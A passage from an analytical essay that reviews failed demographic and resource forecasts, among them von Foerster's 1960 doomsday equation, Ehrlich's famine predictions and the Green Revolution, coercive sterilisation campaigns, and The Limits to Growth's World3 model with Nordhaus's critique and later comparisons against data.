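where *t* is the year and *t*₀ is the date at which *N* becomes infinite. With ordinary percentage growth the doubling time stays the same for ever. With this equation, when *k* is close to one, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves, so an endless series of doublings fits in before *t*₀. The three authors fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

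$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

For 1960 the bracket is 66.87. Raised to the power 0.99, that is about 64.1, so *N* is 2.79 billion. The actual population was about 3.02 billion. At the start of 2026 the bracket is 0.87 and *N* is about 205 billion.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
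| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2026 (January) | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

For more than thirty years, the equation's figures for world population were too low. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead in 1994. But the equation needed the growth rate to keep rising, and the actual rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and then fell. It dropped below the equation's rate in the mid-1970s. Because totals change slowly, the actual population took another twenty years to fall below the equation's figure.

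The fit failed because its one assumption, that more people means faster growth, stopped being true. The assumption had held roughly for two thousand years, while births per woman changed little and better farming and medicine let more children live. Once parents had fewer children, growth slowed although technology kept improving. A curve fitted to the years before 1958 could not show this. The paper's calculation that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years shows only how steady the old pattern had been.

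It is debatable how seriously they meant the forecast. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper itself gives an error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, thinks the whole paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some control mechanism to hold population down. The paper did call for a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the average family to a little above two children, and suggested heavy taxes on larger families as one option. That proposal seems sincere, and average family size worldwide has since fallen to roughly that level, mostly without such taxes.

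In the Popular Science retrospective *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, DeGeurin (2026) credits von Foerster with expecting food to keep up with population growth, which Ehrlich did not expect.

### Short wheat and short rice

Food production kept up with population in the 1960s and 1970s largely because breeders developed shorter wheat and rice plants. The Haber–Bosch process had by then made nitrogen fertiliser cheap, but the tall wheats of India and Pakistan couldn't use much of it. When heavily fertilised, they grew heavy ears on long, thin stems and fell over, which farmers call lodging, and the grain rotted or went uncut. Lodging limited yields however much fertiliser farmers applied.

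Norin 10, a Japanese wheat, has genes that make the stem respond only weakly to the plant's own growth hormone. The stem stays short and stiff, and more of the plant's growth goes into grain. Orville Vogel, a breeder in Washington State, crossed Norin 10 with American wheats and sent seed to Norman Borlaug, an American who had been breeding wheat in Mexico for the Rockefeller Foundation since the 1940s. Borlaug had been growing two generations a year at sites far apart in latitude and altitude, which produced wheats that grew well whatever the day length. Because most varieties are sensitive to day length, they grow badly far from where they were bred, but Borlaug's could be taken straight from Mexico and grown in the Punjab.

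In 1966 the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released IR8, a semi-dwarf rice that inherited its short height from a dwarf Taiwanese parent.

India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966 and Pakistan 42,000 tonnes the following year, but the seed did little without other inputs. Short wheat grown without fertiliser yields about as much as tall wheat. Fertiliser does little for a plant short of water, so the crop also needs irrigation, and farmers in the Punjab were sinking private wells that gave them water when they wanted it. Farmers also needed a dependable price, because those who borrowed to buy seed, fertiliser and a pump could be ruined if a large harvest made prices collapse. In 1965 India set up one body to recommend farm prices and another to buy grain at them, and Pakistan supported its wheat price too.

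| | 1964–65 | 1969–70 | 1990–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, India: tonnes per hectare | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Wheat, India: million tonnes | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Wheat, Pakistan: tonnes per hectare | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Wheat, Pakistan: million tonnes | 4.6 | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Rice, India: tonnes per hectare | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Rice, India: million tonnes | 39 | 40 | 74 |

The first column shows a good year. India had severe droughts in the next two, so a comparison with 1966 would overstate the benefit of the new seed. India's extra eight million tonnes of wheat would feed roughly 45 million people, and its population grew by about 55 million in those five years. Part of the extra wheat came from additional land, since farmers switched fields to wheat once it became profitable.

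Rice yields rose more slowly because much Indian rice grows in monsoon floodwater, which drowns short varieties such as IR8, and because IR8 was vulnerable to pests. Someone judging India's food prospects by rice, its main crop, could still have been pessimistic in 1970.

The Paddocks would have abandoned India and fed Pakistan, but both countries raised their wheat yields by about the same amount with the same seed. India reached Ehrlich's extra 200 million people in about 1982. The grain available per person rose from about 400 grams a day in the drought year of 1967 to 455 in 1981 and 510 in 1991. Imports fell from some ten million tonnes in 1966 to under one million in 1981. Indians were not eating much better by 1981 than in the early 1960s, when they had about 470 grams a day, but they were growing nearly all of their grain themselves.

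### Smaller families

The other half of the explanation is that parents had fewer children. When Ehrlich was writing, women had just under five children each on average, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. The average is now a little over two. Ronald Bailey reports in Reason on a study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think the rate may already have fallen below the 2.1 that keeps a population level. Population still grows because so many people born in the high-fertility years are of childbearing age. The number of people added each year kept rising until about 1990, more than twenty years after the growth rate peaked.

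Birth rates fell for several reasons, and demographers disagree about how much weight to give each. More children survived, so parents who wanted two or three grown children no longer needed to have six. Girls stayed at school, women took paid work, and families moved to cities, where a child costs more and earns less. Contraceptives became cheap and easy to get. Ehrlich gave much the same list to the Christian Science Monitor, with government-sponsored education first.

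Family planning programmes helped in some places. From 1977, health workers in Matlab, a district of Bangladesh, took contraceptives door to door in some villages, and fertility fell faster there than in the comparison villages. But Brazil had no national programme, and its fertility fell from about six children per woman to under two and a half in forty years. The economist Lant Pritchett found in 1994 that the number of children women said they wanted accounted for about 90% of the difference in fertility between countries, so the supply of contraceptives could account for only a fairly small part.

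By 1968, birth rates were already falling in Taiwan and South Korea. Donald Bogue, a demographer at the University of Chicago, wrote in 1967 that the population explosion was ending and that growth would be close to zero by about 2000. Growth slowed less than he predicted, to about 1.3% a year in 2000, but his error was much smaller than Ehrlich's.

### The famines that did occur

For a few years the pessimists seemed to be right. Harvests failed in several countries in 1972, the Soviet Union bought huge amounts of American grain, and the price of wheat roughly tripled by early 1974. There were famines in Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh. The table gives rough sums of the usual estimates for the largest famines, all of which are highly uncertain.

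| Decade | Deaths (millions) | Largest famines |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 15–20 | Bengal, China, Java, Vietnam, Soviet Union |
| 1950s and 1960s | 16–46 | China 1959–61, Biafra |
| 1970s | 2–4 | Cambodia, Bangladesh, Ethiopia |
| 1980s | 1–2 | Ethiopia, Sudan, Mozambique |
| 1990s | 1–3 | North Korea, Somalia |
| 2000s | under 1, leaving out the disputed toll in Congo | Darfur |
| 2010s | about 0.5 | Somalia, South Sudan, Yemen |

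Ehrlich's forecast of hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s was at least fifty times too high. The world death rate, which he had said must rise substantially, fell from about 13 per thousand people in 1968 to between 10 and 11 in 1980.

Governments and armies caused most of the deaths in the table, directly or by neglect. In China, officials reported inflated harvests, the state took its share based on those figures, and the country kept exporting grain in 1959 while villagers starved. The Nigerian army blockaded the rebel region of Biafra. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia worked people to death on starvation rations, and the Ethiopian government of the 1980s was fighting a war in the provinces that starved.

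The 1974 famine in Bangladesh is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it first appears, even though the country was crowded and had been hit by floods. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person that year than in any other year between 1971 and 1976. Labourers lost their wages when the floods stopped farm work, rice prices soared, and the United States held up food aid because Bangladesh had sold jute sacks to Cuba. Sen argued that people starve when they can't buy or claim food, which can happen even when there is enough of it. He also observed that democracies with a free press have almost never had a famine. Poverty and drought still matter, since a blockade does less harm to richer people with plenty of stored food. But a forecaster who compares only population and harvests will miss most famines and predict some that never happen.

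### Did the warnings help?

In a 2009 essay, partly reproduced by the Environment & Society Portal, the Ehrlichs replied to their critics that the book was still useful "despite its flaws". They wrote that their scenarios had been far off, especially in timing, because they had underestimated the resilience of the world system, but that scenarios are meant to make people think about the future, not to predict it. That is a fair defence of the scenarios, but it does not apply to the first page, which is not part of them and makes its claims unconditionally.

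Some of Ehrlich's defenders also count children who die of ordinary diseases because they are underfed. That total may well be in the hundreds of millions since 1968. But such deaths were already common when Ehrlich wrote, and he forecast that things would get worse. The undernourished share of the world's population fell from about a third around 1970 to about 8% in 2024.

Ehrlich's wording and the dates are both problems for the stronger claim that the alarm brought on the measures that prevented disaster. Ehrlich wrote that the famines would come whatever crash programmes anyone began. Borlaug was crossing dwarf wheats in the 1950s, the rice institute dates from 1960, and *The Population Bomb* went on sale in May 1968, just as Indian farmers were harvesting 16.5 million tonnes of wheat, a third more than their previous record.

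Earlier warnings have a better claim to have helped raise crop yields. Fear of hunger, and of the communism that might follow it, was one reason the Rockefeller and Ford foundations paid for crop research in Asia. The same fear led Johnson to put pressure on India, which probably hurried the farm reforms, though India's food minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, had already wanted most of them. None of this required a forecast that famine was certain. If Washington had taken the Paddocks' advice, it would have cut off food aid to India the year before India's record harvest.

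Borlaug gave the pessimists more credit than most of their critics do. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said the new farming, by then called the Green Revolution, had won a temporary success and given man "a breathing space". He thought it could provide enough food for three decades, but that the gain would not last unless population growth also slowed.

A rough calculation suggests he was partly right. If the population had kept growing at 2.1% a year from 3.55 billion in 1968, it would now be about 12 billion. The world's cereal harvest has grown from about 1.2 billion tonnes to a little over 3 billion. That is about 15% more per person than in 1968 with today's 8.3 billion people, but it would be about a fifth less with 12 billion, so slower population growth mattered a good deal. The calculation probably understates how many people farmers could have fed, though, because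 they would have grown more to meet higher demand, and a large part of today's grain goes to animals and fuel. His three decades also ended in 2000, and grain per person has risen since.

Ehrlich also answered that the population problem had been "financed" with "a credit card issued by the atmosphere". The quotation appears in a tribute by Population Connection (2026), the campaign group he co-founded as Zero Population Growth. Making fertiliser does burn a lot of gas, and farming has emptied aquifers in the Punjab. These are serious problems, but they are not what he forecast in 1968.

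### Compulsion

The forecasts also had consequences because people used them to defend population control policies. Vogt suggested paying poor people to be sterilised. Ehrlich wanted population control at home "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". When an Indian minister proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He conceded that this was coercion but said it was in a good cause.

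In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in India, and her son Sanjay began promoting sterilisation. Officials had quotas to fill, and teachers could lose pay if they didn't bring in enough people. Police rounded up men in some villages, and some families needed a sterilisation certificate to keep a ration card. Doctors sterilised more than eight million people in 1976–77, most of them men, and an official inquiry later counted over 1,700 deaths. Voters voted the government out in March 1977. Sterilisations fell below a million in the following year, and the programme's reputation suffered for much longer.

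China's one-child policy, which began in 1979–80 and lasted until 2015, was larger. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out about 20 million sterilisations, many of them forced. Song Jian, a missile scientist who helped design the policy, had learned about European population models at a conference abroad and used similar ones to argue that China had far too many people.

The benefit of coercion under China's one-child policy was doubtful. Chinese fertility had already dropped from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three before the policy began, although the campaigns of the 1970s also used considerable pressure. Sen compared China with Kerala, an Indian state with high female literacy and no such law. Between 1979 and 1991, fertility fell from 2.8 to 2.0 in China and from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala.

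The forecasters' share of the blame is harder to settle. India had been running family planning programmes since 1952 for its own reasons, and Western support went well beyond Ehrlich's book. *Why has low fertility become a polarized issue?*, a history of the debate, describes how governments, foundations, the World Bank and the United Nations invested heavily in family planning, often with demographers' support, because they believed that economic growth required lower fertility. Ehrlich did not design the Indian campaign, but he told a very large audience that catastrophe was certain and compulsion was justified, which made it easier for outsiders to ignore what was happening.

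### Ehrlich's death and the PNAS tribute

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. He had never withdrawn his main thesis, and had called *The Population Bomb* "way too optimistic". Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) praised him as a giant of evolutionary biology, while the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* (2026) called him a false prophet. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, credited him with alerting the public to environmental damage but wrote that his overemphasis on population had influenced oppressive policies.

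The argument started again on 18 November, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, one of the most cited scientific journals, published a tribute that called Paul Ehrlich a visionary. Demsas (2026) writes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that the tribute mostly describes a butterfly researcher whose interests "extended" to the human population. It gives *The Population Bomb* one paragraph, which mentions that critics objected to the book's tone and its "failed predictions" (quotation marks in the original). Demsas objects that the tribute leaves out Ehrlich's support for compulsory sterilisation, and argues that a scientific journal should deal seriously with predictions that proved wrong. Bolt (2026) made a similar complaint in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, published on the conservative site Townhall.

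Demsas's title goes too far. In 1964 Ehrlich and the botanist Peter Raven explained how butterflies and the plants they eat drive each other's evolution, and biologists still build on that work. But she has the stronger case about the tribute. The famine forecast made Ehrlich famous, and the quotation marks around "failed predictions" suggest the failure is a matter of opinion. The hundreds of millions of starvation deaths he forecast for the 1970s did not happen, and the death rate fell.

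## The Limits to Growth and its computer model, 1972 to today

The famine forecasters mostly looked at one limit, food. In the early 1970s a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used the computer model World3 to try to forecast population, food, industry, minerals and pollution together. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens presented the results in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). They concluded that if existing trends continued unchanged, growth would stop within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden fall in both population and industry. By 2008 the book had sold more than 30 million copies in 30 languages, according to *Reducing consumption key to a sustainable future* (2008), a press release from Australia's national science agency.

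The Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*, was started by Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist who thought the world was badly managed. He and others founded it in 1968 and had recruited 75 members of 25 nationalities by 1970 (Hecox, 1976, *Limits to Growth Revisited*). That June they invited Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer, to a meeting in Bern. Forrester had developed system dynamics, a method that represents a factory or a city as a set of quantities that change one another through equations, and he produced a first world model within weeks. The Volkswagen Foundation provided $250,000, and a team of seventeen under Dennis Meadows expanded Forrester's second version, World2, into World3. The publisher hired a public relations firm and launched the book at the Smithsonian Institution in March 1972.

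### The exponential reserve index

*The Limits to Growth* contains a simpler calculation that doesn't need World3, and critics have quoted it more than any of the computer's results. It gives how long each of 19 fuels and metals would last if its use kept growing. The formula is the one the imaginary copper forecaster of 1970 used, *T* = ln(1 + *gs*)/*g*, where *s* is the reserve life and *g* the yearly growth in use. The book calls *T* the exponential reserve index. It is the number of years until total use, (e^(gT) − 1)/*g* times today's annual use, equals the reserves.

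For copper, known reserves would last 36 years at a constant rate of use (*s*), but the US Bureau of Mines expected use to grow by 4.6% a year (*g*), the middle of a range from 3.4% to 5.8%. With that growth, the formula ln(*gs* + 1)/*g* gives 21 years. With five times the reserves, *s* is 180 and the result is 48 years.

These inputs were reasonable for the time. The book's figure of 308 million tons for copper reserves is almost certainly in short tons, which would match the 1970 USGS figure of 280 million metric tons. The book gives a reserve life of 36 years instead of 43 because the team divided by consumption, which probably included recycled scrap.

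| Resource | Reserve life in 1970 (years) | Expected growth in use (% a year) | Exponential index (years) | Index with five times the reserves (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1 | 9 | 29 |
| Silver | 16 | 2.7 | 13 | 42 |
| Zinc | 23 | 2.9 | 18 | 50 |
| Oil | 31 | 3.9 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6 | 21 | 48 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 4.7 | 22 | 49 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6 | 95 | 154 |

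The *Limits to Growth* team used the exponential index to show what growth does to a fixed stock, and they added that real supplies would depend on ore grades, costs, new mining methods and substitutes. Critics often treat the index as a list of predicted dates, which isn't quite fair. For example, in a comment printed with the critique *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992), the economist Robert Stavins wrote that by the team's estimates gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead should already have run out.

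But the more generous figures were wrong too. Counting from 1970, five times the reserves of gold would have run out in 1999, and five times those of silver, copper, natural gas, oil and zinc between 2012 and 2020, yet companies still produce all six.

For copper, both assumptions were wrong. Output grew by about 2.3% a year, half the expected 4.6%. At the expected rate, output in 2025 would have been more than three times its actual level. Miners have also extracted, or now hold in reserve, about 1.7 billion tons, six times the 1970 reserves. At the actual growth rate, five times the 1970 reserves would have lasted 71 years, until 2041, so much of the error came from overestimating demand.

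The team expected little from new discoveries, for the same reason Jevons gave about coal. When use grows at a rate *g*, doubling the reserves adds at most ln 2/*g* years, the time it takes for use to double. For copper, at 4.6% growth a year, that is 15 years.

Behrens built a more detailed model of a single metal, resembling chromium, with a 400-year reserve life. The price stays low for decades because better mining methods make up for poorer ore. When they no longer can, the price climbs, and buyers use less and switch to other metals. Mining ends after 125 years, with about 5% of the metal still in the ground, and doubling the reserves adds only 20 years. This model included prices and substitution, which critics accused World3 of leaving out.

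### How World3 works

World3 tracks a single worldwide figure for each of five quantities: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, non-renewable resources and pollution. One "resource" stands for every fuel and metal, and one "pollutant" stands for long-lived poisons such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides. The program starts in 1900 and recalculates everything step by step until 2100.

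Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. People have children, who later have children of their own. Factories produce output, and part of it goes into building more factories. Other loops hold growth back. People die and machines wear out. If food per person falls, the death rate rises, though capital also shifts into farming. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. As resources run down, each ton takes more capital to extract, which leaves less for everything else.

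The team drew about a hundred curves, each linking two quantities, and the curves vary a lot in quality. Resource use per person rises steeply with industrial output per person and then levels off, which roughly matches the history of steel use in many countries. Desired family size falls as output per person rises, after a delay of a generation or two. The curve for pollution and health is a guess that ten times the 1970 level of pollution would hardly affect life expectancy and a hundred times would affect it greatly. The team tried other shapes and reported the same overall pattern.

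The delays matter as much as the loops. A newborn girl takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having only two children each. Pollution can take twenty years to make people ill. A separate model of the insecticide DDT illustrated the problem. If farmers had begun cutting its use in 1970 and stopped by 2000, the level in fish would still have risen for more than ten years and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995. *The Limits to Growth* compares the world to a car whose driver is blindfolded and follows a passenger's directions, where the delay does little harm at walking pace but is fatal when the car keeps accelerating.

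For the "standard run," the team assumed that people would go on behaving as they had since 1900 and that the world had enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. In the run, about 95% of the original stock is still in the ground in 1970. If use grew by 4% a year from then on, the 250-year supply would last 60 years by the reserve formula, and twice that supply would last 76.

In the standard run, industry declines well before resources run out because they become too expensive, as in Jevons's account of coal. As output grows, the mines get poorer and extraction takes more and more capital. Eventually new investment no longer replaces the machines that wear out, and the stock of factories starts to shrink. Farms and hospitals need fertiliser, energy and equipment from those factories, so food and services shrink too. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people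 are young, then falls as hunger and poor health care push up the death rate.

*The Limits to Growth* left the vertical scales off its graphs and repeated that no run was a prediction. Yet it also stated that without major change growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This is a conditional forecast with a deadline of 2072, and it rests on the claim that no plausible change to the model's numbers would remove the collapse.

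### How the model treated technology

To support that claim, the team added technologies to the model one after another. Most of the changes took effect in 1975.

| Change to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also, recycling cuts new resources per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| Also, pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
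| Also, farm yields double | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control instead of the doubled yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| Doubled yields and perfect birth control | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution together |

Growth ends before 2100 in every run. Some of these assumptions were generous for 1972, and the team admitted that the cut in pollution was probably unrealistic. But each technology in the model improves once and then stays fixed, while industry keeps growing by a percentage every year. If pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter, total pollution is therefore back to its old level once output has doubled twice, which takes about 35 years at 4% growth. The team reported this result in the run with doubled yields, where industrial output soon quadrupled and pollution returned to its earlier level.

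If pollution or resource use per unit of output instead fell by 4% every year while output grew at the same rate, the totals would stay level, and a 250-year supply would last 250 years. The collapse therefore depends on whether technology improves in a limited number of steps or keeps improving at a steady rate.

The team expected technological progress to end because new technology requires capital, takes time to spread and causes problems of its own, and because pollution gets harder to remove as cleanup proceeds. They cited a sugar factory where removing all the organic waste from the water would cost a hundred times as much as removing 30% of it. Rising costs are a real difficulty for any single method of cleaning, but they matter less when engineers can replace the process. Power companies, for example, get rid of nearly all their sulphur emissions when they switch from coal to gas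 or wind.

The team also tested limits on growth in World3. When it held population constant from 1975, industry kept growing until it had depleted the resources, so in the model the population control that Ehrlich wanted would not have prevented collapse. When the team also held industrial capital constant from 1985, the collapse disappeared, though resource shortages eventually reduced output. The model became stable only when the team combined both limits with the new technologies.

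### The critics and Forrester's reply

On the day of the book's launch, Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, of the research institute Resources for the Future, argued in the *Washington Post* that the results were very sensitive to assumptions about poorly understood relationships, and that the uncertainty grew the further ahead the model projected. Gordon (1976), a senior fellow at the same institute, quotes their review and adds criticisms of his own. He thought the team had wrong data on resources, overstated the cost of controlling pollution, ignored prices, and hid the difference between rich and poor countries by treating the world as one unit. Gordon accepted that growth has some ultimate limit but called imminent physical limits "unproven and unprovable". He still thought the book was right that population growth needed to slow and that polluters should pay.

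Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, a review of the book for the *New York Times*, made the clearest argument about technology. Demand in the model grows exponentially, they wrote, while technology can at most double reserves and yields or cut pollution by three-quarters. They also pointed to a run of Forrester's World2 in which crowding slowed population growth to zero before any collapse. The MIT team had changed that assumption so that crowding raised the birth rate. If that is right, overshoot and collapse was a less robust result than the team said, since a different guess about crowding could remove it.

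The reviewers expected that within 50 years people would probably be using nuclear fusion, the kind of virtually endless energy source that economists call a backstop technology. Those 50 years ended in 2022, and no fusion plant yet sells electricity.

In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex published *Models of Doom*, a book examining both models. They thought the data were too sparse for the purpose in several places. When they reran the model with resources and pollution control improving by one or two percent a year, the collapse no longer occurred.

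Nordhaus's first attack, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data," also from 1973, was harsher. He complained that Forrester had not drawn a single relationship in World2 from actual data. As evidence, he plotted birth rates against income for several countries next to the curve in Forrester's model. Birth rates were lower in richer countries, but Forrester's curve rose with income.

Forrester replied to Nordhaus in *Policy Sciences* in 1974. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends the model, quotes the reply in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Forrester said that Nordhaus had taken one equation, which gives the effect of income on births when food, crowding and pollution stay the same, and compared it with countries where all three differed. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose, much as in the data.

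Forrester was right about that graph, and Nordhaus's mistake is easy to make with linked equations. But the reply doesn't address the larger complaint, that the modellers chose most of their curves by judgement. A model with dozens of adjustable curves can be set in many ways that all reproduce seventy years of fairly smooth growth but can forecast very different futures. Bardi himself agrees that modellers who skip statistical tests deserve criticism. By 1992 Nordhaus had softened somewhat, acknowledging that the MIT team had tried to fit some equations to data and praising how carefully they had documented the model.

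### Nordhaus's growth model

In 1992 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and Randers published an update called *Beyond the Limits*, and Nordhaus answered it with a much smaller model. He wanted to show that a few lines of algebra could reproduce the decline, and that one change could reverse it. Output *Y* depends on technology *H*, labour *L*, resources *R*, land *D* and capital *K*:

$$Y = H\,L^{0.6}\,R^{0.1}\,D^{0.1}\,K^{0.2}$$

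The exponents are roughly the shares of world income that go to each input. Nordhaus then made four simplifying assumptions:

- Labour grows with population, at *n* = 1% a year.
- Land is fixed.
- Each year the world uses 0.5% of the resources that remain, so resource use falls by *μ* = 0.5% a year.
- Capital grows in step with output.

If technology improves at a rate *h*, output per head grows at

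$$g = \frac{h - 0.2\,n - 0.1\,\mu}{0.8}$$

The term 0.2*n appears because more workers have to share the same land and a limited flow of resources. The term 0.1*μ is the direct effect of depletion. With Nordhaus's numbers, the two terms come to 0.20% and 0.05% a year, so population growth causes four-fifths of the drag.

| Productivity growth, *h* (% a year) | Growth in income per head (% a year) | Income per head after 100 years (start = 1) |
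|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.19 | 8.9 |

Without technical progress, income per head in the model falls by about 0.3% a year for ever. If productivity grows by more than 0.25% a year, income per head rises for ever. Productivity growth in rich countries has historically been 1% to 2%. Because such a small change in one number turns permanent decline into permanent growth, Nordhaus thought the MIT team had no grounds for calling collapse the basic behaviour of the system.

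His formula also rests on the generous assumption that the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, which means that other inputs can replace resources almost without limit. If the elasticity is below one, resources stay essential. The next table shows how output changes if resource use falls while everything else stays the same, with resources starting at a 10% share.

| Resource use, compared with today | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 |
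|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 91% |
| 10% | 79% | 53% |
| 1% | 63% | 9% |

When resource use has fallen by half, the two cases look nearly the same. When it has fallen to a hundredth of its original level, one economy is poorer and the other produces almost nothing. Economists estimating the elasticity mostly have data from small changes, so they have difficulty telling which case applies.

Nordhaus's threshold also changes if resources are essential. Output then eventually grows only as fast as productivity minus the rate of decline in resource use, so income per head rises only if productivity growth (*h*) exceeds population growth (*n*) plus that rate of decline (*μ*). With his figures, the threshold is 1.5% a year, in the middle of the historical range, instead of 0.25%. It drops to 0.5% if population stops growing, and progress aimed at saving the scarce resource would also make it easier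 to meet.

Nordhaus accepted the general point. He listed four "lethal conditions" under which decline is unavoidable without technical progress: essential resources, essential land, a population that grows whenever incomes rise, and a pollutant that builds up towards a catastrophic threshold. He wrote that "a price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it", and that critics would have gone too far if they had claimed the pessimistic case was impossible. He thought the dispute was about facts, such as how easily capital can replace land or fuel and how fast technology improves, and that neither side could settle it with theory. His position was more modest than the one some economists took in 1972.

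### Nordhaus's estimate of the drag

Nordhaus then tried to measure how much limits would slow growth from 1980 to 2050. He compared a world with actual supplies to an imaginary one in which today's resources stay available in any quantity at today's prices. The difference between the two is the drag on growth.

| Source of drag | Loss of world output in 2050 (%) | Loss of growth (percentage points a year) |
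|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3 | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 2.0 | 0.029 |
| Land | 3.6 | 0.052 |
| Greenhouse warming | 2.0 | 0.029 |
| Local pollution | 3.0 | 0.044 |
| Total | 19.4 | 0.309 |

The combined loss of output is slightly less than the sum of the separate losses because each one applies to what the others leave. Growth in income per head would be about 1.3% a year instead of 1.6%. Resource and environmental limits would reduce output in 2050 by a fifth, but income per head would still be about two and a half times its 1980 level, instead of three times.

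Half of the drag comes from energy, an estimate Nordhaus based on his own 1970s model of fuel supplies. The mineral estimate extends a detailed study of copper. He called the climate figure very tentative, and most later estimates of the damage are higher. The economist Martin Weitzman, who commented on the paper, thought that spending on pollution control understated the true cost, perhaps by a factor of two or three. Tripling the figure for local pollution would raise the total to about 0.4 points. Even doubling the whole estimate would leave growth of about 1% a year. These figures don't cover a catastrophe of the kind in Nordhaus's fourth lethal condition, which his method can't detect.

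Nordhaus reported estimates that resource depletion had caused about a quarter of a percentage point of the 1.5-point slowdown in American productivity growth in the 1970s. Between 1973 and 1989, output per hour fell by 3.5% a year in American oil and gas production but rose by 6% a year in copper mining. He also found that most resource prices had fallen relative to wages over the previous century.

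Nordhaus was less careful with the alternative that *Beyond the Limits* proposed. The book described a stable world with industrial output of $350 per person, which Nordhaus said would mean the living standard of Somalia or Chad. Dennis Meadows told him that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. By Nordhaus's own conversion, that meant an income of about $1,900 in 1990 prices, five times as much but still less than half the world average at the time.

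### Comparisons with the data

Several researchers have checked the 1972 runs against later data. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), Graham Turner, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three scenarios: the standard run, one in which society adopts every available technology, and one in which it also limits growth. He looked at population, food, industrial output, pollution and resource use. The standard run came closest on all five, according to Capital Institute's *Papers & Events*, a commentary on the study. Turner said that the main claims against the model were false. His *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014) extended the data to about forty years and again found that the standard run fitted well.

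Charles Hall and John Day reached a similar view in American Scientist (2009), where they found the model's values for 2008 very close to the data. They conceded that long data series are hard to obtain and that many countries had largely brought sulphur under control.

The measures of resources and pollution are the weakest part of these checks. Nobody records a combined stock of the world's resources, so Turner used energy supplies instead, and the result depends on how much fuel one thinks is still in the ground. For pollution he used carbon dioxide in the air, which has risen. But the pollutant in World3 is a poison that directly shortens lives and reduces harvests, and carbon dioxide doesn't have those effects at present levels.

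In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios. Her summary of the work, the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), lists the model's main variables, including fertility, mortality, and services per person. The two scenarios that fitted best both show growth stopping within a decade or so. One starts with twice the standard run's resources and collapses because of pollution, while the other assumes a great deal of new technology and declines without collapsing. The standard run, which ends in a resource collapse, was no longer among the best two. The scenario with the smallest decline fitted worst, but Herrington wrote that the differences between scenarios were "rarely big and sometimes insignificant".

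That last finding matters more than the ranking. The scenarios share the same history up to the 1970s and most of the same equations afterwards, so they stay close together until growth ends in one of them. A good fit up to 2020 mainly confirms that population and industry grew at about the pace the model assumed. Von Foerster's equation also fitted the data closely before its one assumption failed. The MIT team wrote that each run was valid only up to the point where growth stops, so the data have not yet tested the collapse itself.

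Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, started from the 2005 version of World3 and used a computer search to find the parameters that best match the record. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, with most peaks higher and a few years later than before. The largest changes were to the lifetime of factories, the delay before pollution does harm and the time it takes to build on land. The new parameters improve the fit, but the model's structure is unchanged. If the original equations wrongly limit technology, adjusting their parameters will mostly produce collapses that fit the record better.

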